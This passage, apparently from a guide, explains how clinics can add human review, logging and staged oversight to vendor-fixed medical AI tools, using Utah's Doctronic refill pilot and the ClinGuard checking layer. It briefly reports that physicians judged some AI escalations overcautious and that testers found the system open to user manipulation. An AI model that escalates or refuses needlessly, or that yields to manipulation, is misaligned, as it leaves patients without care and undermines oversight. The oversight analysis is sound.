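# Adding human review and monitoring to medical AI tools whose autonomy the vendor has fixed

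## What the vendor has fixed and what the clinic can still change

Medical AI tools use machine learning to do part of a clinic's work, such as writing up consultations from recordings, reading retinal photographs or brain scans, answering patients' messages, preparing orders or renewing prescriptions. Hospitals and small practices mostly buy these tools from vendors, who have usually decided before the sale which steps the software completes alone and which wait for a person.

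A clinic can rarely change how much autonomy the vendor gave the tool, but it can add its own checks. Staff can review outputs before they take effect or check a sample afterwards. The clinic can also keep a written record of the ways the tool might hurt patients and agree in advance when to switch it off. How much these checks achieve depends on where the vendor's design allows them.

### Autonomy as a design choice

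A tool's *autonomy* is how much it does, and puts into effect, without a person approving it first. This is separate from how capable the tool is, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue for AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. An agent is software that takes actions in some environment, such as a patient record system, to carry out a request. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its maker requires it to ask before every step, while a crude one can have a great deal. Their example of the second kind is an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

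Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels according to the role that remains for the user. The differences show best when the task stays the same, so suppose that a clinic has a refill tool, which handles patients' requests to renew a medicine they already take. The clinician could have any of these roles:

- *Operator*: the clinician does the renewal and calls on the tool for help, for instance to find the last kidney test. The tool carries out nothing that the clinician has not asked for or approved.
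- *Collaborator*: clinician and tool divide the work, and the clinician can edit the tool's part or take it over at any moment.
- *Consultant*: the tool plans the work and does it, and asks the clinician for preferences or expert knowledge along the way. The clinician can pause it and request changes, but may have no means of taking over.
- *Approver*: the tool renews prescriptions by itself and turns to the clinician only when it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs a signature.
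- *Observer*: the tool renews everything. The clinician can read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues raise the problem of rubber-stamping at the approver level, where a user who is otherwise little involved in the work may approve things carelessly. They leave open how a designer should prevent this.

Their essay addresses developers, who can pick a level. A clinic more often faces *vendor-fixed autonomy*, which it cannot change or can change only through settings that the vendor offers. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, comes closer to the buyer's position. In its procedure, an organisation first assesses what an agent can technically do, which sets a ceiling, and then decides how much of that to permit. If the risk is too high, reviewers lower the permitted level. If the risk is still too high when a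 human starts every task, the organisation does not deploy the agent in that form.

At the middle level of this scheme, an agent may act without prior approval only if a person can reverse the action or the organisation can limit the damage some other way. A programmer can roll back a change to source code, but nobody can take back a command that has already run in a chemical plant. Staff can cancel a prescription renewal, but only until the pharmacy hands over the tablets. The procedure makes good sense, but it assumes that the organisation can lower the agent's level of autonomy. Zheng and colleagues demonstrate it on a data engineering agent within their own company, whereas a clinic that has bought a product may only be able to turn it on or off.

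Suppose the vendor of the refill tool chose the observer level. The tool renews 500 prescriptions a week without asking, and 2% of the renewals are wrong, meaning that a prescriber who had read the chart would have refused or changed them. That makes 10 wrong renewals a week, or about 520 a year, all of which go to the pharmacy unless someone intervenes. The clinic and its figures are invented, but Utah has allowed a pilot in which software renews some prescriptions.

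### Tools that draft, tools that issue a finding, tools that act

The most familiar drafting tool is the ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes the note. Oracle, which sells one of the large electronic record systems, says clinicians review, edit and sign the notes its scribe drafts. Several trusts in Britain's National Health Service have used this scribe, and Oracle quotes a chief clinical information officer in London who says staff review and approve the notes. Other products draft replies to patients. For example, Oracle's Message Center Agent suggests answers to patients' messages, including those about prescription renewals, and adds a summary of the relevant history (Oracle, 2026).

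The vendor of such a tool has fixed what the software listens for, how it composes the text and what it leaves out. The clinic can usually decide who gets access. If nobody intervenes, the draft remains a draft and the patient waits. But some of the output influences clinicians before anyone signs. The Message Center Agent also marks incoming messages as high priority or urgent, and a clinician who reads those first has already acted on the software's classification.

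The larger danger is that a clinician will sign the tool's output without reading it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. *The VIBE-HI framework* (Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, 2026), a paper mostly about AI-written software, summarises older research which found that over-reliance affects experts as well as novices, that simple training does little against it, and that it leads to errors of both commission and omission. A clinician makes an error of commission by signing a draft renewal at the wrong dose, and an error of omission by overlooking an interaction because the software raised no warning.

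A second group of products issues a finding. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines retinal photographs of people with diabetes and gives a screening result that no clinician needs to interpret. Such software compares its measurements with a cut-off that the vendor has locked. A lower cut-off would catch more disease but send more healthy people to the eye clinic, and the practice that bought the product cannot change the setting. The practice can still choose whom to photograph and where to send the results. Unless someone intervenes, the result stands, and a patient with a false negative goes home until the next screening.

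Imaging triage also works at a threshold that the vendor has set, but its output matters much less because a radiologist still reads every scan. The software looks for signs of a condition such as a stroke and alerts a specialist or moves the scan up the queue. If everyone ignores an alert, or the software misses a stroke, the scan is handled as it would have been without the software. This may no longer hold for missed strokes if staff start to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a scan is normal.

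Other tools take actions themselves, such as refill agents, automated calls to patients, and Emmie, the patient-facing assistant from the record-system company Epic. Patients of Ochsner Health had rescheduled more than 14,900 appointments through Emmie by March 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026). The vendor has fixed which actions the software may complete and when it hands over to a person, and the settings a clinic can change tend to cover local rules and content. If nobody intervenes, the action goes through. ECG Management Consultants' *Don't Automate the Mess* advises health systems that governance matters more the further a tool moves from suggestion to action. That seems right, though the type of action matters at least as much. A wrong appointment is easy to correct, but wrong advice in a phone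 call takes effect once the patient hears it, and the clinic can then only call back.

### What Oracle and Epic let a customer configure

Two 2026 products show how hard it can be to tell from a vendor's description where a tool belongs. In February, Oracle added order creation to its scribe for US customers (Oracle, 2026). The software listens to the consultation and drafts orders for laboratory tests, imaging, follow-up appointments and prescriptions, including refills. It draws on the patient's earlier orders, the physician's favourites and the organisation's ordering preferences. It also proposes dosages, according to HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026).

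A clinician still has to sign off on the AI's work. Oracle says that physicians review and approve the drafts, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Seema Verma touts Oracle Health’s AI future, calls out rival’s ‘epic mistake’* reports that Oracle's agents can send prescription and laboratory orders themselves after a human approves. This is a *review gate*, a point at which an output or action waits until a person approves, edits or rejects it. Customers can set ordering preferences that affect what the draft contains. Oracle's announcement does not mention a setting that would let an order go out unsigned, or one that would make the gate stricter.

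How much review a signature provides depends on how orders are signed. Oracle's record system lets a user sign orders one at a time or, according to Oracle's *Place Orders*, several at once, and a prescriber who signs a dozen drafts together is likely to check each one less carefully. Niagara Health's *Phys Track- Prescriber Workflow* (2025), a Canadian hospital group's instructions for the Cerner software that Oracle now owns, distinguishes proposed orders from orders for cosignature. A proposed order stays inactive until the supervising prescriber signs it. An order for cosignature is active as soon as the first person signs, so the supervisor checks it only after it has taken effect. A clinic could claim under either arrangement that a senior clinician signs every order, but the senior clinician acts as a review gate only for proposed orders.

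Niagara Health wrote those rules for human staff; in an earlier version, a nurse may propose a prescription renewal. A clinic would need to ask the vendor whether an AI tool could be made to submit proposals in the same way, and the answer may change with the version. According to Oracle's *Configure Existing Orders Preferences and Privileges Settings*, the company's newer record system does not recognise proposal privileges in its order search. A clinic that relies on proposals as a review step should retest them after upgrading.

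Epic's Agent Factory lets customers configure far more. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) describes a platform on which a health system can use one of about 120 existing AI features unchanged, adapt it, or build a new agent without writing code. Customers can add local policies to agents and choose when to deploy them. Early adopters already have the platform, and Epic plans to release it widely in 2027. ECU Health, an early adopter, built an agent that summarises requests to transfer patients.

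Whether a clinician still signs depends on the feature. Epic's own scribe, Chart with Art, drafts a note for the clinician to review. Epic's public statements leave it unclear whether a clinician must sign off on the work of agents that customers build. Phil Lindemann, the company's vice president of data and research, told MedCity News in *Epic Is Letting Health Systems Build Their Own Agents* that customers work within "existing guardrails and controls", but he did not list them. A buyer needs to know which actions an agent can complete, whether the customer can add an approval step, and who can remove that step.

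Healthcare IT Leaders' *Epic UGM 2026* (2026), an industry blog, reports that operational teams will be able to configure agents without waiting for a data science project. Agent Factory therefore gives the clinic a new concern, since it has to watch for changes made by its own departments, such as scheduling, as well as decisions made by the vendor. Adam Farren, who runs the competing record-system company Canvas Medical, told MedCity News that hospitals are not ready for the platform and should begin with narrow agents that solve one problem. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but a narrow agent is easier to check.

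The vendor may also change how much the software does on its own. On its product page, Oracle warns that the nature and extent of AI assistance "is subject to change". To address such changes, Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent gained new tools or moved to a new environment. This is still a proposal, so for now a clinic has to find out for itself whether an update has changed which tasks the software only drafts and which it carries out.

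### How much autonomy the tools have in practice

Vendors like to call their products "agentic", a loose word for software that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025, including developers, clinicians and people who install such systems in hospitals. They found that most tools called agentic run as constrained assistants, with firm requirements for human approval. One participant said that software that helps program deep brain stimulators had cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes per patient to five, and that the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect.

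The study's further conclusion that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings is too strong. Seven years before the interviews, US regulators authorised retinal screening software that needs no clinician to interpret its result. The sample helps to explain the overstatement. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues recruited partly through referrals from earlier participants, and they list only two of the twenty as clinical end users, while most of the others research, build or advise on AI. Interviews with twenty well-informed people give a decent picture of how a typical deployment runs, but they are weak evidence that no clinical setting uses fully autonomous AI.

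The finding may also be out of date. In Anthropic's undated interview *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*, Hain says that humans had needed to step in less often over the previous eight to twelve weeks. He was speaking about work at Epic and at health systems in general, to a company that supplies Epic with AI models, so this is weak evidence about clinical decisions. But a clinic that buys a constrained assistant today should not assume that the assistant will still be constrained in two years.

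### The clinic's four points of control

Whatever the vendor has fixed, the clinic has some control over which patients and data reach the tool, which permissions the tool has, what happens to its output, and whether it stays in use. Laws and contracts restrict some of these choices and require others.

Controlling what reaches the tool requires the least help from the vendor. The clinic with the refill tool could send every request for a blood thinner or an opioid to its staff, along with requests from patients whose kidneys are failing. This takes staff time, and it fails when the record is wrong. If nobody entered a patient's kidney disease in the chart, that patient's request will still go to the tool. The clinic also has to be able to sort requests before the tool reads them. If the tool reads directly from the inbox where requests arrive, the clinic needs the vendor to provide a filter.

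Permissions determine what the software can access or change. Oracle notes that the functions available in its conversational assistant depend on the organisation and on the user's permissions. If the refill tool ran under an account that could prepare a renewal but not transmit it, the tool could only draft renewals, even if the vendor designed it to send them. The vendor may decline to support such an account, and a product built to complete its task can fail in unexpected ways when it cannot.

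The clinic can hold the tool's output for review before it takes effect, or let it take effect and check it later. Review beforehand is popularly called "human in the loop". *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a chapter of a governance guide for academic medical centres, complains that this has become a compliance phrase that names a design without specifying what it requires of the human. For example, a policy that a person approves every renewal does not specify who that person is, what they look at or how long they have.

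The clinic can also stop using the tool, which is the one control the vendor's design cannot entirely remove. This is workable only if someone else can take over the tool's tasks. A practice that no longer has the staff hours to handle 500 prescription renewals a week will hesitate to turn the tool off, and if it does, patients will run out of medicine.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains with all the current controls in place. Suppose the clinic diverts 100 of the 500 weekly requests to staff and changes nothing else. If the 10 wrong renewals are spread evenly across the requests, the tool will still make 8 of them. If half of them concern the diverted medicines, it will still make 5. The clinic has to know where the tool's errors fall to tell which figure applies. Staff will also make some mistakes on the 100 requests they now handle, and these count toward the residual risk. The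 risk also depends on how serious each error is, since a wrong renewal of a blood thinner can kill and a wrong renewal of a skin cream probably will not.

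## Where a clinic can insert a review step

A person can check a tool's output before it takes effect, after it takes effect, or only when some feature of the case triggers a referral. The options open to a clinic depend on whether it can intercept the output before it reaches its destination, such as a pharmacy, a patient or a chart.

### Approval before the action

In the strictest arrangement, a person reviews every output before it is used. At the clinic with the refill tool, a queue would hold each renewal the tool proposed, with the drug, dose and quantity. A prescriber would read the patient's chart and then release the renewal to the pharmacy, change it or refuse it. The prescriber needs the chart itself because a summary that omits a patient's kidney disease looks just like the summary of a patient with healthy kidneys.

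If each renewal takes two minutes to check, reviewing 500 a week takes almost 17 hours, and the clinic may have bought the tool to save that time.

The clinic also has to decide what happens to a prescription renewal that nobody opens. If the renewal stays on hold, the patient may run out of tablets, and stopping some medicines suddenly is dangerous. If the software releases it after a set time, renewals will go out without review whenever staff are too busy to open them. It is safer to keep the renewal on hold and pass it to a named deputy, with a deadline based on when the patient's supply ends.

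A review step fails when reviewers approve without reading. It can also fail by holding the wrong output. For example, a clinic might stop a prescription when the tool has already texted the patient that the renewal is done.

Utah's AI policy office posted a draft law in November 2026 that defines what should count as review. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a blog post on the draft, a licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. The draft lists five practices that do not qualify:

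- reading only some of the outputs
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it
- verifying only that the software ran or that the form has no blanks
- releasing the output by default if no clinician objects
- leaving the review to a clinician who is overloaded, or who lacks the time or information to judge each output

The draft has no bill number yet, and the office has asked for comments. A clinic anywhere could still check its own policy against the list. The last item is the hardest to apply because the clinic would have to decide how many renewals an hour are too many.

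### Review after the action

In retrospective review, the output takes effect at once and a person checks it later. The refill tool would send each renewal to the pharmacy, and a prescriber would read it that afternoon or the next morning. If the renewal was wrong, the prescriber would cancel it, or call the patient if the pharmacy had already handed over the tablets.

Reviewing a tool's actions after it has taken them is usually the easiest kind of review to add to a closed product, meaning one whose steps the clinic cannot alter, because the clinic needs only a complete log of what the tool did. The log has to include the information the tool used as well as its decisions. A vendor's monthly summary is not enough, because staff need to identify a specific prescription renewal in order to cancel it.

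No renewal waits for a reviewer, so there is no timeout, but the review still has a deadline. Suppose that by the next morning pharmacies have handed over half of the 500 renewals, including 5 of the 10 wrong ones. A prescriber who then reads all 500 and spots every wrong one can cancel 5, but has to phone the 5 patients who already have the tablets. If the review is a week late, the clinic can still learn what mistakes the tool makes, but most of the patients affected will have started taking the medicine.

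A backlog is also easier to overlook when renewals go out before review, because patients get their medicine whether or not anyone reads the log. A clinic can therefore stop reviewing without noticing. If renewals have to wait for approval, patients complain within days when the reviewer is away.

### Escalation on a trigger

A tool can also finish ordinary cases alone and send the exceptions to a person. The trigger might be a drug on a list, an overdue blood test, conflicting records or a patient who asks for a human. In a Utah pilot, a company called Legion uses software to renew psychiatric medicines. The software must pass the case to a clinician if it detects suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

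A clinic should find out which software checks for each trigger. A rule that reads the drug name from the record is easy to test, and the clinic may be able to run it before the request reaches the tool. A trigger for mania is harder to test because the tool has to recognise mania in what the patient writes. A patient who reports finally having some energy may be recovering from depression or becoming manic. If the tool misreads the message, it may both renew the wrong medicine and fail to refer the case.

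The clinician who receives an escalated case needs to know what triggered it. The renewal should stay on hold until someone decides, and the patient should know it is waiting. Otherwise the request can sit in an inbox nobody is responsible for while the patient assumes the pharmacy has it. If triggers fire too often, staff who see mostly harmless cases may start to approve them without much thought.

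### Places to intercept a closed product

The simplest place to add a review step is the vendor's settings. A product may have a switch that makes it draft instead of send, or a list of the drugs it may handle. The clinic needs an administrator account and a way to test the setting, for instance with a made-up patient, before the first use and after every update. The clinic should also know who else can change the setting, including the vendor's support staff.

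A second option, if the tool works inside the record system, is for an administrator to give it a draft-only account, so that its orders wait unsigned in a prescriber's inbox. This fails if the tool works under the login of a clinician who can sign orders, or if it has a separate connection to the pharmacy. If the record system runs on its vendor's servers, the practice may have to ask that vendor to create the account.

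A hospital may also be able to hold the refill tool's messages before they are sent out. Hospital systems exchange orders, results and prescriptions as structured messages, and larger hospitals usually route them with software called an interface engine. An engineer can write a rule in the engine that holds every message from the tool until a prescriber releases it. The hospital needs control of the engine, a field that identifies the tool as the sender, and a screen that shows the prescriber which messages are waiting.

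Holding messages can create new errors. The chart may list a renewal as sent while it is still in the queue, and a doctor reading it will think the patient has the medicine. The sending system may also get no acknowledgement and send the message again, which could produce two prescriptions. The engineer therefore has to have the status of each held message sent back to the record, and test what happens after a rejection. Small practices rarely have their own interface engine, and even a hospital that has one cannot hold a renewal that the vendor sends to the pharmacy from the vendor's servers.

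If the clinic can sort requests before they reach the tool, it can also limit which patients or drugs the tool handles. It could start with a few low-risk medicines and only patients whose records staff have recently checked, and add more later.

The clinic might also delay the output for a fixed period in which staff can stop it. This requires a scheduling setting in the product, or control of the messages. If staff open only 300 of the 500 renewals before the delay ends, and the errors are spread evenly, 4 of the 10 wrong renewals go out unread. A four-hour delay that starts on Friday evening may end before anyone can check the output, so the delay should count only the hours when someone is on duty. Utah's draft would not count such a delay as meaningful review, because the renewal goes ahead by default, but it is still better than immediate release if the clinic cannot get a true hold.

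Sometimes a clinic cannot insert any of these review steps. With an AI phone agent, for example, the clinic can only restrict which calls the agent takes and read the transcripts afterwards. With a refill tool that sends renewals from the vendor's servers, the clinic can limit who uses it, review the log and ask pharmacies to query anything odd. If the vendor will not provide a log, the clinic can only decide whether to use the product.

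### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the tool runs on real cases while staff work as before and cannot see its outputs. Software stores each output for later comparison.

Suppose the clinic tries the refill tool this way for four weeks. Its prescribers decide all 2,000 requests themselves, and the tool's decisions go into a file. The two sets of decisions differ in 120 cases. A second prescriber then reads those 120 charts, without knowing which decision came from the tool, and judges which was right. At five minutes a chart, this takes 10 hours. If 2% of the tool's decisions are wrong, the file will contain about 40 errors, and most of them should be among the 120. When the tool and the first prescriber make the same mistake, the comparison will not reveal it, so the second prescriber should also read some of the 1,880 cases in which they agreed.

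The method exposes no patient to the tool's errors, and prescribers judge independently because they have not seen its answers. However, the clinic pays for the tool during the trial without saving any work. It also doesn't learn how prescribers will behave once they can see the tool's suggestions, including whether they will catch its mistakes.

A clinic can run a silent trial of a product that can receive real cases and store its answers without showing or sending them to anyone. This is often possible with imaging software, since a hospital can send it a copy of each scan and keep the results out of the radiologists' worklist. An AI scribe can save its drafts to a folder that clinicians do not open, although it still has to record the patients. A tool that takes actions needs a test mode or an account without permission to complete them.

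Tools that talk to patients are harder to test. Each question depends on the patient's last answer, so the tool needs the patient's participation to gather information. A clinic can replay old messages through such a tool, but the replay will not show how patients would have answered its follow-up questions.

### ClinGuard, a separate layer of checks

A hospital with enough engineers could put its own software between an AI tool and the record system. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes such a layer, designed at Duke University for coordination tasks such as referrals and discharges. An AI assistant proposes an action, and ClinGuard checks it before it takes effect.

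The checks run in a fixed order against a snapshot of the patient's data:

1. Does the tool have permission to take this action for this patient?
2. Does every claim in the proposal point to a source in the record?
3. Does the action satisfy the institution's policies, including any steps that must come first?
4. Is the proposal complete and consistent?
5. How risky is the action, who is responsible for it and who has to sign?

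ClinGuard then approves the proposal, returns it for revision, vetoes it or escalates it to a person. Approved actions are sent through connections that have only the permissions they need. High-risk orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them. ClinGuard also keeps a log in which each entry depends on the previous one, so that later alterations can be detected.

People write the rules, which give the same verdict whenever the proposal and data are the same. The rules replace vague policy terms with measurements. For example, "dangerously unstable circulation" might become a mean arterial pressure below 65 for more than 15 minutes. If the software has to interpret free text and its confidence is below a cut-off, it cannot approve the action. Wu and colleagues suggest 0.9 as a conservative starting cut-off, with higher values for irreversible actions such as medication changes.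 They would tune the cut-offs in shadow mode and have clinicians review each change before it goes live.

For the refill tool, a rule could stop any renewal of the diabetes drug metformin if the record had no kidney test from the past year. The rule would not help a patient whose last test was normal but whose kidneys had since failed, because ClinGuard compares a proposal with the record and cannot detect changes that the record doesn't show.

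Wu and colleagues demonstrated the system on MIMIC-IV-FHIR, a collection of stored hospital records, not in live care. They do not claim that it improves safety or reduces work, and the trial at Duke is still a proposal. An important unknown is how often such a layer would block harmless actions. Wu and colleagues point out this gap in earlier work, in which software that monitors AI agents stopped all 162 staged attacks in a test that included no harmless cases.

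Vendor tools can feed their outputs into ClinGuard through adapters, but only if they hand over a proposed action before carrying it out. A product that sends prescriptions from the vendor's servers would bypass ClinGuard.

### Utah's staged review of Doctronic

The fullest public example of staged review is an AI service that renews prescriptions for people in Utah. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its licensing division have agreed with the service's maker, Doctronic, to suspend enforcement of certain licensing rules. Patients choose from about 190 medicines and pay $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). They verify their identity and photograph the label or bottle, and the software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent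 changes in health.

The procedure appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries signatures from October 2025 despite its title. It has three phases:

- *Phase 1:* for the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- *Phase 2:* for the next 1,000 patients, renewals go out first and physicians review every one afterwards. The description of this phase sets no deadline for the review.
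- *Phase 3:* physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. They also analyse escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

A case can go to a physician at any stage. The software must refer it if, for example, Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. If the software cannot match the name on the label to the patient, however, it declines the request and offers an email address for technical support.

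Published accounts differ from the signed agreement on how to count the first 250 cases for review. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article that draws on Politico, describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and Nonalgorithmic gives a similar count. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system", with no separate count by class, though the office's director can amend the procedure in writing.

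The list of permitted drugs has at least nine classes, so a count by class would require at least 2,250 reviews before release. With only 250 patients in total, spread over about 190 drugs, physicians would see little more than one patient per drug on average. The first phase could end with very few patients on the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, which are both on the list.

Even after reaching 250 patients, Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before the phase can end, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The agreement requires the company to measure how often physicians and the AI agree, among other things, but it does not set a passing score. In Legion's pilot, by contrast, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. But 250 cases is a small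 sample. If physicians would disagree with 3% of a tool's decisions in the long run, the tool would still pass the first stage about one time in eight.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the programme's immediate suspension and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that each refill calls for a fresh clinical assessment, and that without one a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen took the same view in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), which gives overdue laboratory work and new drug interactions as examples of what a prescriber has to consider.

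State officials refused the next day, saying that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every refill. That is a fair defence of the first phase, but the pilot is meant to remove this safeguard in stages. The board's objection applies mainly to the later phases, and for those the state could only promise to check the results first.

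The first results came from physicians who reviewed the AI's work before release. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the rest overcautious.

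These figures give some idea of how escalation would perform alone. In 100 cases, physicians agreed with about 19 escalations and wanted more information on 6 or 7 of the renewals. If they had read only the escalated cases, they would have missed about a quarter of those they thought needed something further. The 6 or 7 renewals may not all have been wrong, since a physician may ask for a blood test that turns out normal. The gap could also be larger than it looks, because the physicians judged from information the AI had gathered and might not have known about a symptom it didn't ask about.

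Doctronic has publicly reported 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, according to Nonalgorithmic, which notes that the figures are the company's own. The state's 91% agreement figure would fail the 98% test in Legion's pilot if both programmes counted agreement the same way. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no reports of serious safety incidents. The company had rated the system's disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses to deliberate manipulation by users, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

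Independent evidence is scarce. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary that criticised the lack of plans to evaluate the programme independently or to publish Doctronic's own findings. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the state had promised to share findings, and the five-month figures partly fulfil that promise. But the figures probably come from Doctronic, which has to report such agreement rates to the state every month.

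Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that physicians were still reviewing every order in July 2026 and that the company expected to automate refills soon. According to company data that journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic cites, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is under 26%, far below the 72% in the state's results, which presumably cover only requests that reached a recommendation. The agreement's original 12 months ended in October, but on 1 December Nonalgorithmic still described the pilot as running under such an agreement, which suggests that the state extended it. It is unclear whether the pilot had left the first phase by then.

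The state has approved more pilots with the same structure. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a second general refill service, August AI, whose prescribers will review refills before release at first and after release in later phases. The state is also bringing in more expertise and third-party evaluators, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

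A clinic can learn from Utah how to stage a review, but it may not be able to impose the same stages. Doctronic agreed to them in return for relief from licensing rules, and the state can cancel the agreement at any time. A clinic that buys a finished product has less leverage. It would also have to find its own reviewing physicians, whom Doctronic provides in Utah.

### A staged plan for the refill tool

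If the clinic persuaded its vendor to support a draft-only account and copied Utah's numbers, the first phase would last half a week and the second another two weeks. At a 2% error rate, the first 250 renewals would contain about 5 wrong ones, too few to show which drugs are prone to errors. The clinic would do better to count renewals separately for each group of medicines and to set a minimum period, such as three months, so that slower problems have time to appear.

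If prescribers reviewed every renewal after it was issued instead of approving it beforehand, patients would get their medicine sooner, but the clinic could no longer stop errors before they reached patients. Prescribers would still read 500 renewals a week, so the clinic would save staff time only by reviewing fewer of them.

For instance, the clinic could keep prior approval for the 100 weekly renewals that involve high-risk medicines and check 10% of the other 400 afterwards. Prescribers would then read 140 renewals instead of 500, which cuts their weekly review time from almost 17 hours to less than 5. If the errors are spread evenly, prescribers would see 2 of the 10 wrong renewals in time to stop them and about 1 more in the later sample. The remaining 7 would reach patients every week without anyone at the clinic reading them.

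## How many errors human review removes

Under the staged plan for the refill tool, a prescriber would open about 3 of the 10 wrong renewals each week, but could still approve them. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs shown to a reviewer that the reviewer notices and corrects. Studies have found catch rates from about 20% to over 90%, depending largely on who reviews the output and what they can check it against.

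### A formula for the errors that remain

A clinic can estimate how many errors will get past its reviewers:

remaining errors = N × e × (1 − r × c)

N is the number of outputs, e is the tool's error rate, r is the share of wrong outputs that reach a reviewer, and c is the catch rate. N × e is the number of wrong outputs the tool produces, and r × c is the share of them that review removes. The value of r equals the overall review rate only if staff pick outputs for review at random.

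For the refill tool, N × e is 500 × 2%, or 10 wrong renewals a week. If the prescribers' catch rate is 0.6, reviewing every renewal (r = 1) leaves 4 errors, and reviewing a random 20% (r = 0.2) leaves 8.8. If the clinic finds a rule that selects 20% of the renewals but captures 70% of the errors, r is 0.7 and 5.8 errors remain.

If each renewal takes two minutes to review, reviewing 20% of them takes about 3.3 hours a week, compared with almost 17 hours for all of them. The rule therefore achieves 70% of the benefit of full review in a fifth of the time.

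Such a rule is hard to find. The clinic's four-week silent trial produced about 40 errors, and if 28 of them fell within the selected renewals, the clinic would estimate r at 0.7. With so few errors, the true value could easily be 0.55 or 0.8, which would leave 6.7 or 5.2 errors a week, respectively.

The formula also uses a fixed catch rate, c, although a prescriber with 100 renewals to read will probably read each one more carefully than a prescriber with 500. At five minutes each, the 100 selected renewals would take a little over 8 hours to review. If the catch rate then rose to 0.8, the number of errors remaining would be 4.4, almost as few as with full review, in half the time. Both the 0.8 and the original 0.6 are guesses, and most of the catch rates that researchers have measured in doctors are lower.

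### Physicians who edited erroneous message drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors correct errors in AI drafts. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician received 18 messages from fictitious patients with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them.

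On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, a catch rate of about 0.33. Only one of the 20 corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Five of the 20 physicians caught that error.

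Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each erroneous draft without edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. In clinics that monitor their *override rate*, the share of a tool's outputs that clinicians reject or change, such edits raise the rate without making the patient safer. For example, a physician might soften the tone of a message but overlook the blood clot.

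The physicians also liked the drafts. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted them and 75% considered them safe to use.

This study is small, with four errors and 20 physicians from one region. The physicians knew that no real patient would receive the replies, which may have made them less careful. A renewal may also be easier to check than a message, because the prescriber can compare the drug and dose with the chart. On the other hand, 22% of the drafts were wrong, over ten times the refill tool's error rate, and reviewers tend to be more alert when errors are common. If the refill clinic's prescribers did no better than these physicians, full review would still leave 6.7 of the 10 errors.

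### Radiologists who saw planted wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

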